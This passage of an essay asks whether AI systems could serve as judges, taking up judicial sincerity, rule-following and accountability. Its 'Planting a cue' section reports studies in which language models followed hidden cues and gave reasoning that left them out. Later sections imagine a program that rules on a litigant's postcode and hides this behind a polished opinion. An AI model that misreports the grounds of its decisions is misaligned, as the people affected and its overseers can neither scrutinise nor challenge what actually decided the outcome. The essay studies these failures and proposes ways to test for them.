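Shapiro defended judicial honesty mostly by its effects. Judges who have to say what they think have less room to abuse their power, and the public has less cause for cynicism. He granted that this argument might be no more than rule-utilitarianism, which favours a rule because following it has the best results over many cases. Schwartzman objects that most people don't regard lying as wrong only when it turns out badly. He wants to derive a duty of sincerity from what judges do, using premises that formalists, pragmatists and almost everyone in between could accept.

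He first claims that judges must have reasons. A trial judge can answer an objection with just "overruled" and give no reason, but she must have one, or her ruling is arbitrary. The buyer and the seller bring arguments to court and can expect someone to weigh them. If they had wanted an arbitrary answer, they could have tossed a coin. The burglar never agreed to be in court, so he has an even stronger complaint if the judge has no good reason for sentencing him to two years. Both complaints rest on a principle from liberal political thought that officials use power legitimately only if they have reasons that the people subject to it could in principle understand and accept.

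Judges must also publish their reasons. A judge cannot independently check whether her reasons are as good as they seem to her, so other people need the chance to test them. Schwartzman adds that judges take more care when they expect critics, and that readers can point out a prejudice or supply information the judge lacked. Litigants want reasons too. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, reported that her court offered parties an immediate decision if they would forgo a written opinion. In her nearly five years there, nobody had accepted.

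So far a judge could meet every requirement without believing a word she publishes. The legal philosopher Martin Golding thought it unfortunate if a judge did not hold the reasons she gave, but irrelevant to whether the decision was justified, which depends on how well she reasoned. Schwartzman concedes that Golding has found a real gap, between these two principles:

1. Adjudication is legitimate only if the judge has a sufficient reason for the decision and makes it known to the people it governs.
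2. Adjudication is legitimate only if the judge believes that a reason is sufficient for the decision and makes it known to the people it governs.

A judge who publishes a sound argument that she privately thinks is worthless can satisfy only the first principle, while one who sincerely believes a bad argument satisfies only the second.

Schwartzman gives two arguments for adding the second principle. A judge is more likely to find a sufficient reason if she publishes only reasons she believes are sufficient. And if she conceals her real grounds, nobody can challenge them, so public argument about her decision no longer improves the law. He then tightens the principle, because a judge could otherwise satisfy it by including one honest reason among ten dishonest ones. She may discuss reasons she thinks are insufficient but may not assert them as her own.

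Both arguments rest on the effects of sincerity. Schwartzman thinks judges must justify a decision to the people it governs out of respect for them, and he would not trade that duty for good results. But he also requires sincerity, because it helps fallible people carry out the duty. He makes sincerity a condition of legitimate adjudication, not of adjudication as such. An insincere judge has still given a judgment, so if Schwartzman's principle rules out AI judges, it makes AI judging illegitimate rather than impossible.

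### Judges who would rather compromise

Critics of sincerity think good judges must sometimes hide their real views. Suppose J's two colleagues write an opinion that orders the seller to pay on both grounds, and this time J thinks the ground about disclosing every fault is wrong. If they won't remove it, Schwartzman would not let J sign that part. J has to write separately, and the court ends up with a fractured ruling, a weaker precedent and perhaps some bad feeling among the judges. The legal scholar Scott Idleman adds that courts get some of their public standing from unanimity, or at least the appearance of it.

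Schwartzman replies that this treats sincerity as one consideration to weigh against others, when the seller is entitled to a justification whether or not his judges get along. He also doubts the supposed harms of sincerity. Appellate judges expect to disagree, and in some countries with stable law each judge routinely gives a separate opinion. His principle also allows compromise, since judges who prefer different reasons can still publish one that they all think sufficient. He sees no need for each judge to give their best reason, as some purists insist, once the parties have an adequate one.

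The historical evidence about legitimacy is thin on both sides. The US Supreme Court worked hard to be unanimous in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which held school segregation unconstitutional, and much of the South resisted anyway. Schwartzman admits that nobody knows how a divided decision would have fared. He also points out that the Court kept broad public support after *Bush v. Gore*, the bitterly split ruling that ended the 2000 presidential election dispute. That shows a court can keep public support after one such case, but not what would happen if it were often openly divided.

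He allows one exception, when laws are profoundly unjust and a judge may have to choose between applying the law, rejecting it openly, resigning, and lying about what it requires. He thinks such cases should be rare in a constitutional democracy.

Most of these excuses for insincerity would not apply to an AI judge. Insincerity may be tolerable in human judges because they have to get along with their colleagues, but a single program has no colleagues, and a court that used three different programs could publish the reasons that all three supported.

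### An AI with no "real views"

Volokh accepts that an AI judge cannot be sincere, but he writes that it cannot be insincere either, because it has no "real views". He says it should give reasons that support its decision, not explain why it reached it. The true explanation might be a long series of calculations that means nothing to a human reader. He thinks people are in much the same position. A judge often cannot say with confidence why she believed one witness and not another, so she offers an explanation that she hopes will persuade.

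This comparison conflates insincerity with poor self-knowledge, which makes a judge's account of her decision unreliable but does not make it a pretence. A judge who is mistaken about why she came to believe the buyer may still believe both him and the reasons she gives. Schwartzman would even call someone sincere who misreads her own mind, provided she says what she thinks she believes.

Volokh's description, "neither sincere nor insincere," is also harder to satisfy than it seems. Schwartzman defines a speaker as insincere if she intends to say something she doesn't believe, so a speaker who is neither must not have intended to say it. An AI judge that chose its words deliberately and believed none of them would therefore resemble a judge who signs an opinion he thinks is wrong. Volokh's description fits only a system that has neither beliefs nor intentions about its words. Even that system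 would fail the second principle, which requires a judge to believe the reason, not merely to avoid pretending.

Volokh replies, much as Golding does, that the quality of the judgment is what matters. He imagines Judge Hal, whose programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for applying them, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against binding precedents. If expert readers find Robby's opinions more persuasive and more consistent with the rules, Volokh would choose Robby and not worry that only Hal "follows rules". He calls this a form of utilitarianism about choosing judges, but adds that the judgments themselves needn't be utilitarian, since a panel of Kantians could use the same method to pick the AI whose rulings they thought most Kantian.

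### Is a persuasive opinion a public justification?

Volokh would condemn a judge who admitted choosing a result because it was most likely to please the voters who could re-elect him. His own program also chooses a result by its effect on an audience. It orders the seller to pay because the best opinion for that result would persuade more retired judges than the best opinion for any other. But the program has no career to advance, and Volokh can answer that voters may reward anything they like, while the retired judges have to say whether they agree with the opinion as a matter of law. Their agreement is at least evidence that the opinion's reasons are good.

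The published reasons also affect the program's decision. In the invented figures used earlier, the order to pay £500 won by 0.66 to 0.61, on the ground that a remark about noise is not a warning. If the seller refutes that ground on appeal, the buyer's next best argument scores only 0.48, and the program would rule for the seller. A human judge who had made up her mind before looking for reasons might find another one, so in this respect the program's decision depends more on its stated reasons than hers does.

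The opinion leaves out the comparison that decided the case. The seller reads a confident account of why his remark was inadequate, but he doesn't learn that the program also wrote an opinion in his favour that 61 in 100 retired judges would have accepted. He cannot challenge the comparison because nobody has told him about it. Golding might say, rightly, that this makes no difference to whether the reasons are sufficient. But Schwartzman also requires publication so that people can scrutinise the grounds on which a judge acted, and the opinion alone gives them only part of those grounds.

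A court could fix much of this by publishing the runner-up and the scores. It could also adopt Schwartzman's ban on asserting reasons that the judge thinks insufficient. Suppose adding the argument about disclosing every fault would raise the opinion's score from 0.66 to 0.68, because a few readers find only that argument convincing. A sincere judge who rejected the argument would leave it out. The program would include it, but its designers could bar any argument that fewer than half the panel would accept on its own. With rules like these, an opinion chosen for its persuasiveness could serve as a public justification, although the seller would then know that the court considers his case almost evenly balanced.

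### Fluent prose

Elisabeth Paar, a legal researcher at the University of Graz, thinks this approach mistakes a text that looks like a judgment for an actual judgment (*404 Justice Not Found*, 2026). She grants that even experts may be unable to tell an AI's opinion from a judge's. But she thinks a text counts as a judicial opinion because of how its author decided the case and because the author understood what they were doing.

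Paar divides a judge's work into establishing the facts, applying the law to them, and giving reasons. Her example of the first is a lawsuit by residents of a small town who blame a chemical company for their cancers. The judge has to deal with distressed families and rival scientific experts and decide whom to believe. She thinks this takes an understanding of people and the physical world that AI systems lack. When the law leaves a choice open, the judge must make it herself and defend it. A system that has learned from past rulings would tend to fill the gap with the statistically likeliest outcome.

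She also argues that judges give reasons for themselves as well as for others. Techniques for explaining AI mostly help outsiders understand a decision, for example by showing them which facts in the file carried the most weight. Some use a second model to approximate the first, so the explanation does not come from the system that decided. A language model can write the explanation in good legal English, but its passages on the facts, the evidence and the law all come from the same statistical process, whereas in a real opinion each describes a different kind of work.

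Paar wants giving reasons and deciding to be parts of one process. On this view, a judge must not reach a result she cannot justify in law, and she must decide in a way that her written reasons can reproduce. Volokh's program would meet the first demand fairly well, because it cannot adopt a result it cannot defend. It would fail the second, because it decides by comparing scores but gives written reasons about gearboxes.

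However, her argument about reasons depends heavily on her arguments about facts and law. She says that if AI could master those two tasks, putting the reasoning into words would be feasible. On this view, an AI judge lacks a decision worth explaining. She supports that claim mainly by describing how current systems work, and infers that their limits are differences of kind that will probably never disappear. The description may be accurate and still not support a forecast that far ahead. She also accepts that human judges are opaque, and that the mismatch is between AI and our present conception of a judge, which a society could decide to change. Her "cannot" therefore depends on that conception, and a legislature that wanted AI judges could reply that it intends a different role.

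### Whether a language model believes or asserts anything

Volokh was writing about software that did not yet exist, and he more or less assumed it would have no views. Philosophers now dispute whether language models have beliefs, because the models do much of what we expect believers to do.

The case that an AI can have beliefs starts from the role beliefs play. On a common view, to believe that a seller knew about a fault in a car is to be in a state that represents him as knowing, and that guides what one says and does. Suppose a program answers that the seller knew, however the buyer phrases the question, relies on that answer when it works out the compensation, and revises it when the seller produces a garage report that found no fault. If a human did all of this, we would say she believed it. Anyone who denies that the program does needs to say what else belief requires, and "being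 made of neurons" is a weak answer without a reason why neurons matter.

Sceptics can point out that the same program will argue just as fluently that the seller knew nothing if someone tells it to. Barristers also argue the side they are given, but a barrister usually has her own opinion about the case, and the program may not. It would help to test whether the program consistently reaches the same answer when nobody has assigned it a side. In Choi's experiment, ChatGPT's legal answers changed when he reworded the questions, which is evidence against stable legal beliefs in that model. People's answers change with the wording too, though less often when they have made up their minds. A newer model might therefore have settled beliefs about easy questions but no real view on close ones, where sincerity matters most.

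Some sceptics make the deeper objection that a model trained to predict text has learned how people talk about gearboxes, but its words have no connection to gearboxes themselves. The judge in the car dispute probably hasn't seen this gearbox either and relies on witnesses, but she has driven a car and knows what a worrying noise sounds like. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether knowledge can be enough when all of it is secondhand.

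Assertion raises a separate problem, because belief alone doesn't make a statement sincere. Many philosophers think that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth, so that others may ask for a defence and expect a retraction if the defence fails. A language model can produce both, and the seller could test whether they amount to a commitment. If the program withdraws its finding when he shows it new evidence but not when he merely shouts, it behaves like someone who stands by what she says. If it gives way in both cases, it was never committed to the finding. On stricter accounts, passing this test isn't enough, because a speaker can assert something only if others can hold her responsible for its being false, so an AI judge could be sincere only if it could be held accountable.

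A court might avoid the problem by saying that it is making the assertion itself. A press officer can announce a minister's decision without believing in it, because the minister is the one who has to be sincere. Similarly, the program would announce the opinion, and the court would be asserting that the seller knew. This works if someone at the court has read the opinion and agrees with it. When the program decides alone, no one has done so, even if the opinion is issued in the court's name.

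A liar says what he believes to be false, so a system that could lie would have at least some views. Volokh thinks an AI judge won't deceive anyone to win a promotion, unless AIs turn out to have desires that nobody programmed into them. If they did, the AI judge would lose one of its advantages over a human. The objection that an AI has no views to be sincere about would also weaken, because a system that could deceive the seller about its reasons could presumably also be honest with him about them.

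### The oath

US federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons", to do equal right to the poor and to the rich, and to perform their duties faithfully and impartially. Volokh expects an AI judge to do these things because its programmers have made it ignore irrelevant facts and it has passed tests, not because it fears God or values its honour. He thinks an AI judge is impartial if its decisions are. He hesitates only over "faithfully", because the word's root refers to moral commitments as well as results.

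The hesitation is justified, because an oath is a promise, not a forecast. If a judge predicts that she will treat rich and poor alike and then favours a rich litigant, her prediction was wrong. If she promised to treat them alike, she has also broken her word to the poor litigant. Tests can support a very good forecast about a program. Engineers could swap the parties' names and incomes in ten thousand cases and find that the rulings never change. The litigants would then have excellent grounds to expect equal treatment, perhaps better grounds than any human judge could give them, but the program would not have promised it to them.

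To bind herself by an oath, a judge has to understand what she is undertaking and keep to it later when she would prefer not to, and the undertaking has to remain hers until she has carried it out. A program can print the text of the oath, but that doesn't show that it understands it. Its supplier can also replace it next month with a version that has different habits, and the old version cannot prevent this. Locking the software would, but then the engineers would have done the binding. Similarly, a drinker who stays sober because his wife locked the whisky cabinet hasn't made the commitment he would have made by swearing off whisky himself.

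This does not prove that no machine could ever take an oath, though it seems fair to say that none can yet. A human judge's character also comes from other people, and governments can remove her from office. A system might one day keep the same values for years, explain what they require, and refuse instructions that conflict with them, including instructions from its supplier. It would then have much of what makes a person's promise worth having. In the meantime, the official who installs the program could swear that it will treat the poor and the rich alike. The litigants would then have a real promise, though not from the program deciding their cases.

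How much they have lost depends on what the oath is for. It may exist to steady a judge who is tempted to help her friends, in which case a program with no friends does not need it. But if a person takes the oath to accept an obligation to everyone who will come before her, good test results cannot replace it. Even then, a legislature could appoint the program without an oath, and the program's orders would bind the seller. The second view of the oath therefore supports the claim that an AI should not be allowed to judge, but not the claim that it is unable to.

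### A duty only for systems that have views

A defender of AI judges could read the duty of sincerity as conditional: if a judge has views about a case, she must not publish reasons that conflict with them. A pocket calculator never breaks this rule because it has no views, and neither would Volokh's program. This reading has some merit, because a judge who hides her views is dangerous in that those views may be deciding the case, and a system without views doesn't pose that danger.

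Oddly, though, the less a system understands, the more easily it meets the conditional duty. A future AI with real convictions about what counts as a warning would have to keep its written opinions consistent with them, while a cruder program could publish whatever would persuade the panel. Suppliers would therefore have an incentive to insist that their systems believe nothing, a claim that would be hard to disprove.

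A program with no views to hide can still have hidden grounds for its rulings. It might rule against the seller because of his postcode and then write a flawless opinion about the noise. The seller would have the same complaint as a man whose judge secretly disliked him, since he could not challenge what had actually decided his case. Schwartzman's argument from public scrutiny therefore applies even to systems that cannot be sincere. For these systems, it requires the court to publish the grounds on which the result depends and to be able to show that it has done so.

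This is stricter than what Schwartzman asks of Judge J, who may keep his favourite reason to himself. The difference seems fair because J believes the reason he published. When the next seller vaguely mentions a noise, J has to apply the same reason to him or explain why not. A program without beliefs doesn't have to treat its last opinion this way unless its designers build in that requirement.

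## Does an AI decide for the reasons it gives?

A court that lets a program decide cases should be able to show that the program's rulings depend on the grounds given in its opinions. Suppose the law says that a seller must pay for any serious fault he knew about and did not disclose, and the program orders the car seller to pay the £500. The order conforms to the rule if the seller knew about the fault and did not disclose it. It complies with the rule only if the rule guided the decision, so a decision made by coin toss would conform about half the time but never comply.

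Nobody can tell from a single ruling whether a program followed the rule or only reached the same result. Suppose the rule is that sellers who hide faults are liable, and in ten test cases every seller who hid a fault was a dealer and every honest seller was a private individual. A program that always rules against dealers gets all ten right, but it gets the first case with an honest dealer wrong. Following the rule therefore matters partly because it tells people what to expect in the next case. Some philosophers think it also matters for another reason, and that a program could get every future case right and still not be following the rule.

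### A robot on the Supreme Court

*Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (Kerr and Mathen, 2014) imagines that surgeons operate on the wounded Chief Justice of the United States and find machinery under his skin. In the story, he graduated from Harvard Law School in 1979 and had the career that the public record describes. His makers gave him the ability to learn but no political agenda, then left him alone. He believed he was human. His opinions are already law, and in all those years nobody noticed anything odd about them, which is a much harder test than Volokh's blind comparison of ten cases.

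Kerr and Mathen conclude that an AI might be able to perform a judge's duties and still be unable to follow rules or adopt the "internal perspective". This term comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Kerr (2019) names as one of their main sources, along with Wittgenstein. A driver takes the internal perspective on a red light if she treats it as a reason to stop and to criticise people who don't, while an observer who only predicts that cars will stop does not, even if his predictions are accurate.

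*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarizes Wittgenstein's argument about rules. Suppose sellers must warn buyers of serious faults, and a court has to decide whether a car seller who said "it's a bit noisy in second" gave a warning. The court could add a second rule, that a warning must identify the faulty part, but then someone has to decide whether "noisy in second" identifies the gearbox. Any conduct fits a rule on some interpretation, so interpretation can't finally settle whether someone followed the rule. Wittgenstein answers that a shared practice settles it. People learn to apply the rule through training and correction, and they mostly agree about new cases.

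In a passage that Volokh quotes, Kerr and Mathen draw from this two conditions for following a rule. The follower must have the right social history and must attach normative weight to doing what the rule requires. They doubt that an AI could meet the first condition, because it would lack "a childhood, adolescence, and early adulthood".

That seems to me—or rather, to anyone who takes their own story seriously—the weaker of the two conditions.

 

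The robot spent three years at law school, where professors marked his exams, and decades in practice, where colleagues disagreed with him and lawyers tried to change his mind. He learned what lawyers count as a warning in much the same way they do. Anyone who argues that childhood is also essential needs to explain what it adds.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Wittgenstein's point to current language models. It argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. People already evaluate and correct language models all the time, but it is doubtful whether a model recognizes a correction as showing that it was wrong. A judge whose ruling is overturned can see that she misread the rule, while engineers who retrain a program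 may only change what it does. This condition, about normative weight, is harder to dismiss, and it is close to the commitment to the law that Tasioulas thinks AI systems cannot make.

Volokh replies that "Rule-following is as rule-following does," so he would choose between Judge Hal and Judge Robby by their opinions alone. He also wonders whether human judges, when two rules conflict, are following further rules or doing something that nobody would recognise as rule-following. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* notes that much of the work on AI and law takes a similar view, arguing or just assuming that a system that generates the same decisions might reasonably replace the people who make them now.

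The slogan would work for someone who could see everything a program will ever do, but the graders see only ten opinions. Countless rules fit those ten, including the rule against dealers. So even someone who cares only about results, as Volokh does, has a reason to care about compliance, because it is evidence about how the program will decide cases nobody has tested.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

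In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that a machine should not judge even if its record were perfect, so more testing would not answer his objection.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines two judges. The Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, tracks every particle in the universe and uses physics to predict the ink marks that a human judge's printer would have produced. The syntax monster predicts the same document from patterns in existing texts. Both always predict it word for word. Suppose each of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian's true answer is about the arrangement of particles, and the monster's is about how regularly certain characters appear in certain texts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave, because neither answer is the kind of thing that could be even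 a bad justification for an order to pay.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In any desirable legal system, a valid ruling must rest on a rationale of a kind that could justify it.
2. An AI's decisions rest on correlations, and perhaps on causal inferences.
3. Neither of those is a rationale of that kind.
4. So an AI's decisions are not valid rulings in any desirable legal system, even if they match a good judge's decisions word for word.

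The first premise doesn't require a good rationale. "There is a rule that says so" is enough, even if the judge applies the rule mechanically, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that even a tyrant's whim would pass. He also doesn't object to prediction in other jobs. A syntax monster could replace an economist, whose forecasts rest on correlations anyway, and a newspaper could print the monster's prediction of what its literary critic would write.

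He also avoids several familiar objections to AI by granting, for the sake of argument, that the machine is conscious, understands every word it prints, and is completely open to inspection. In the terms used earlier, he argues that an AI may not judge, although his abstract calls AI systems "incapable" of valid legal decisions, which sounds like the claim that an AI cannot judge. He accepts that a legal system could do without rationales, but argues that it would be a bad system to adopt.

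Volokh's program would supply a written opinion, so Tom would at least have reasons to read. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the decision did not rest on reasons added afterwards. A bystander could invent a justification for the monster's bare order, and it makes no difference if the monster prints one itself. This seems right about human judges. If a judge decided the gearbox dispute by tossing a coin and then wrote a flawless opinion, an appeal court that found out would probably set the ruling aside.

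His argument is strongest in close cases, where several outcomes can be justifiable and nobody can say in advance which is right. An outcome is then right partly because a defensible process produced it, and a process based on reasons is easier to defend than one based on correlations. A seller who loses as narrowly as the one in the car dispute has good reason to ask what decided the case.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that his argument means he must also condemn the automated payment orders that judges in many jurisdictions already copy from software, and he isn't sure he can answer the objection that juries give no reasons either. He is less convincing about delay. He says nobody has to choose between backlogs and AI judges, because backlogs come from underfunding, which is a political choice. That may be true of a government, but a claimant can't get the courts better funded before her hearing.

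### Is a reasoning model only a predictor?

The second premise is true of D'Amato's regression, which scored a new case by its resemblance to old ones. It is also more or less true of Volokh's program, which chooses a result by comparing how many readers each opinion would persuade. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks it is true of all AI that develops from present technology. He argues that when people say an AI decides something, they mean that it predicts what humans would regard as correct.

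Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives the example of a system that flags hate speech on social media by predicting what a human moderator would flag. He describes work by Balagopalan and colleagues, who compared two ways of training such systems. One used people's judgments about whether a post broke a rule, and the other used their judgments about whether it had the features that the rule prohibits. The first worked better, because people are slower to say that someone has broken a rule than that a prohibited feature is present. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that progress in AI is generally like this, in that engineers find better predictors but the system is still predicting. He sets aside AI that really has normative reasons as science fiction.

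The description "it predicts the next word" does not fit reasoning models very well. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers, not just text that resembles what people write. The steps also affect what the model writes next. If it writes that sellers must disclose faults they know about, and then that a remark about noise does not disclose a failing gearbox, those two sentences can be among the causes of its order that the seller pay. Predicting the next word is the task that engineers set the network, not an explanation of how the network does it.

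Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that, however many steps the model writes, its rationale still reduces to correlations. A critic can object that a judge's reasoning reduces to neurons in the same way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that this confuses two levels. In his view, neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, and a person's reasoning corresponds to the statistical processes that run on those circuits. He adds that most philosophers think reasoning cannot be reduced to brain processes, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to electronics.

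But he has not shown that statistics is the highest level at which anyone can describe a program, and applying a rule could be a higher one. He also contrasts humans with the machine by saying that human justification happens in conscious reasoning, which is strange because he allows that the machine might be conscious. And his standard is so low that a program would meet it if a legal rule made some real difference to what it decided.

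Models seem to handle rules in a fairly human way. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments about a rule that bans shoes in a flat, which the owner made to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the letter of the rule but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet defeats the purpose without breaking the letter. People take both letter and purpose into account, and earlier studies found a very high correlation between their answers and those of language models. A program that only matched the words of the rule would do badly here. But a model could have learned the pattern of people's answers without using the rule's purpose to decide, so the correlation is evidence of conformity. To get evidence of compliance, researchers have to change something in the case and see what happens to the answer and the stated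 reasons.

### Planting a cue

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful to the extent that it gives the reasons that produced the answer. In the usual test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the cue very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the cue. In an early version of the test, published in 2023 as *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

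In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test on reasoning models, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a cue, its reasoning acknowledged the cue 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models acknowledged cues less often on harder questions. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning. Further training that rewarded correct answers helped at first, but the improvement levelled off with most cues still unacknowledged.

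Suppose a court's program decides 1,000 car disputes, and a stray note saying that the clerk distrusts the seller changes 40 of the rulings. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, ten of those 40 opinions would mention the note, and the other thirty would give an argument about gearboxes that had not decided the case. The rate does not apply to the remaining 960 rulings, where the argument about gearboxes may have been the whole reason for the decision.

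*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a 2025 paper by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, used a test with no planted cue and found very different rates. Models were asked whether one thing was bigger than another, or a similar comparison, and then asked again with the two things swapped. A model that answers yes both times must be wrong once, but some models did this systematically and argued plausibly for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. So the same Claude model usually left out a planted cue but almost never rationalised this kind of contradiction. A court would therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim that its program was "99.96% faithful", because the figure depends so heavily on the test.

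The planted cues may also make models look worse than they are. Copying a professor's answer takes no reasoning, so a model need not write any down. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported tests with cues that took complicated reasoning to use, and the models nearly always wrote that reasoning out. This is reassuring about elaborate hidden schemes, but less so for a court. The influences a litigant would most resent, such as his surname, his postcode or the clerk's opinion of him, are simple enough to affect a decision without appearing in the written reasoning.

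Researchers can sometimes check a model's stated reasoning against what goes on inside it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the carry-the-one method taught in school. On a harder problem where the user had suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to find steps that would lead to it. On an easy square root, though, the written step matched the computation.

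In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues studied internal representations that a model can put into words. This matters to courts because a program might omit a reason it could have reported, or it might be unable to report that reason at all. An order to disclose everything could help only in the first case. Developers also report that stated reasoning is becoming a less certain guide to how their models reach their answers.

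Given these results, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's second premise is too strong as a claim about all AI, because written steps sometimes do contribute to a model's answer, and those steps can include legal rules. But he is right about a ruling where the clerk's note decided the case and the opinion discusses gearboxes. Nobody knows how common such rulings would be in a real court.

### Stockings and sympathetic defendants

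People are not very good at giving their real reasons either. In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked them to choose the more attractive one, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had chosen that face, sometimes by praising a feature that the face they had actually chosen didn't have.

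Judges have feelings about litigants too. Volokh cites *Heart Versus Head*, a 2015 paper in which Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie reported that such feelings often influence rulings in ways the law does not authorise. In one of their cases, a man had pasted a false visa into a real passport, and the judges had to decide whether this was forgery. Roughly 60% said yes when the man was working for a drug cartel, compared with 44% when he was a father trying to earn money for his sick daughter. His motive had no bearing on the legal question. A judge swayed by sympathy for the daughter would presumably have justified the ruling by the meaning of "forgery", without mentioning that sympathy.

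Ebrahimi Afrouzi has two replies to this sort of evidence. The first is that if human judges also lack real rationales, that discredits human judging without justifying AI judges. This is a poor answer to Volokh, who only claims that the machine could be as good as the average judge. If both failed equally, a court might as well use the cheaper one. His second reply, which is better, is that our limited insight into our own reasoning should make us humble, perhaps enough to give up the death penalty, but people can still tell much better decisions from much worse ones. The visa case fits this fairly well, since a gap of 16 points suggests that most of the judges would have ruled the same way whoever the man was.

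The human and machine failures of self-report look like the same kind of thing. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by drawing on shared ideas about what makes a choice sensible, not by observing their own thinking. On this view, shoppers mention the texture of stockings because it seems a sensible reason to choose them. A language model has read millions of such explanations, so the theory would lead us to expect it to say that it added two numbers by carrying the one. Both the shopper and the model can give a wrong explanation without trying to deceive anyone.

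The remedies differ. Lawyers have long known that sympathetic clients do better, and can warn an appeal court about it, but they may not know that a program responds to the layout of a document. That quirk would also affect every court that used the program. However, engineers can test a program for it more easily than anyone can test a judge.

Judges and AI systems may still differ in kind in another way. Kerr and Mathen suspect that no AI treats a rule as binding. If they are right, a judge who misreports her reasons falls short of a standard she accepts, while an AI that does the same never accepted one. Experiments with planted cues cannot settle whether they are right, because someone who sincerely tries to follow the law can also be wrong about what influenced her decision.

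### Is it enough that a ruling can be justified?

Because neither judges nor programs can be relied on to report what produced their decisions, some people now argue that whether a decision can be justified matters more than whether it is transparent. On this view, a court would ask whether the law and the facts support the ruling, and worry less about how it was reached.

Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, treats the duty to give reasons as part of the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, and says that it serves transparency, accountability and legitimacy. A printout of everything that happened inside the program would be transparent in a sense, but the car seller couldn't use it. He can challenge the claim that a remark about noise is not a warning, for example by finding a precedent to the contrary. Transparency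 also doesn't make a ruling any better. A simple formula that adds points for a bad postcode is perfectly transparent, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi would reject an AI's correlations even if everyone could inspect them.

In an easy case, where the law supports only one result, the seller probably needs only a justifiable ruling. But if a case is close enough that most competent judges would accept either ruling, a hidden factor such as his postcode can decide it even when the written opinion is faultless. An appeal court that reads one opinion at a time might never notice that people from his postcode always lose.

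A court could catch much of this by testing what the program's rulings depend on, without understanding its inner workings. If the stated reason the seller lost is that "noisy in second" was too vague, testers can change his remark in the file to "the gearbox is failing" and see whether he now wins. They can then restore the original remark, change his postcode, and check that he still loses. Passing both tests across thousands of files would be decent evidence that the program's stated grounds mattered, though the tests could miss factors that the testers didn't think to vary.

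## Who answers for a ruling made by an AI?

Suppose the testers find that the car seller lost because of his postcode and that his vague remark about the noise made no difference. He will want someone to explain the ruling, someone to overturn it and perhaps someone to blame. These are the three parts of accountability: answerability, correction and sanction. Courts often provide one without the others. For example, an appeal court can overturn a ruling without any further explanation from the judge who made it.

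### How a human judge answers

A human judge who orders a seller to pay a buyer £500 mostly answers for the ruling before the case ends, by listening to the seller's argument and writing down why she rejects it. If the seller appeals, the buyer has to defend the ruling, and the judge doesn't attend.

Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and nobody can test whether they followed the judge's directions, as Kristina Stern (2025) points out in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*. Since people accept these unexplained verdicts, Stern, who sits on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, suggests that their real objection to automated decisions may be the absence of a human and moral framework. The comparison with juries is limited, because a judge still answers for the directions and the sentence.

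The means of correcting a ruling are stronger. An English appeal court can overturn the order against the seller if it was wrong, or if a serious procedural irregularity made it unjust, though the seller usually needs permission to appeal. Judges sometimes correct their own rulings too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that two US judges withdrew opinions containing invented citations, which an intern and a law clerk had produced with generative AI. After a senator wrote to both judges, they explained themselves in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office.

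Judges are rarely sanctioned. The English body that handles complaints about judges considers their conduct and won't reopen their decisions. Congress can remove a US federal judge only by impeaching and convicting her, which it has done eight times. A judge who made an honest mistake about a gearbox would suffer little beyond embarrassment.

### Suing the judge

A party who loses a case usually can't sue the judge. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved, without a hearing, a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. The girl believed she was having her appendix removed. She sued when she found out years later, but in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune. The usual justification for such broad immunity is that losing parties should appeal instead, and that judges should be able to rule without fearing a lawsuit.

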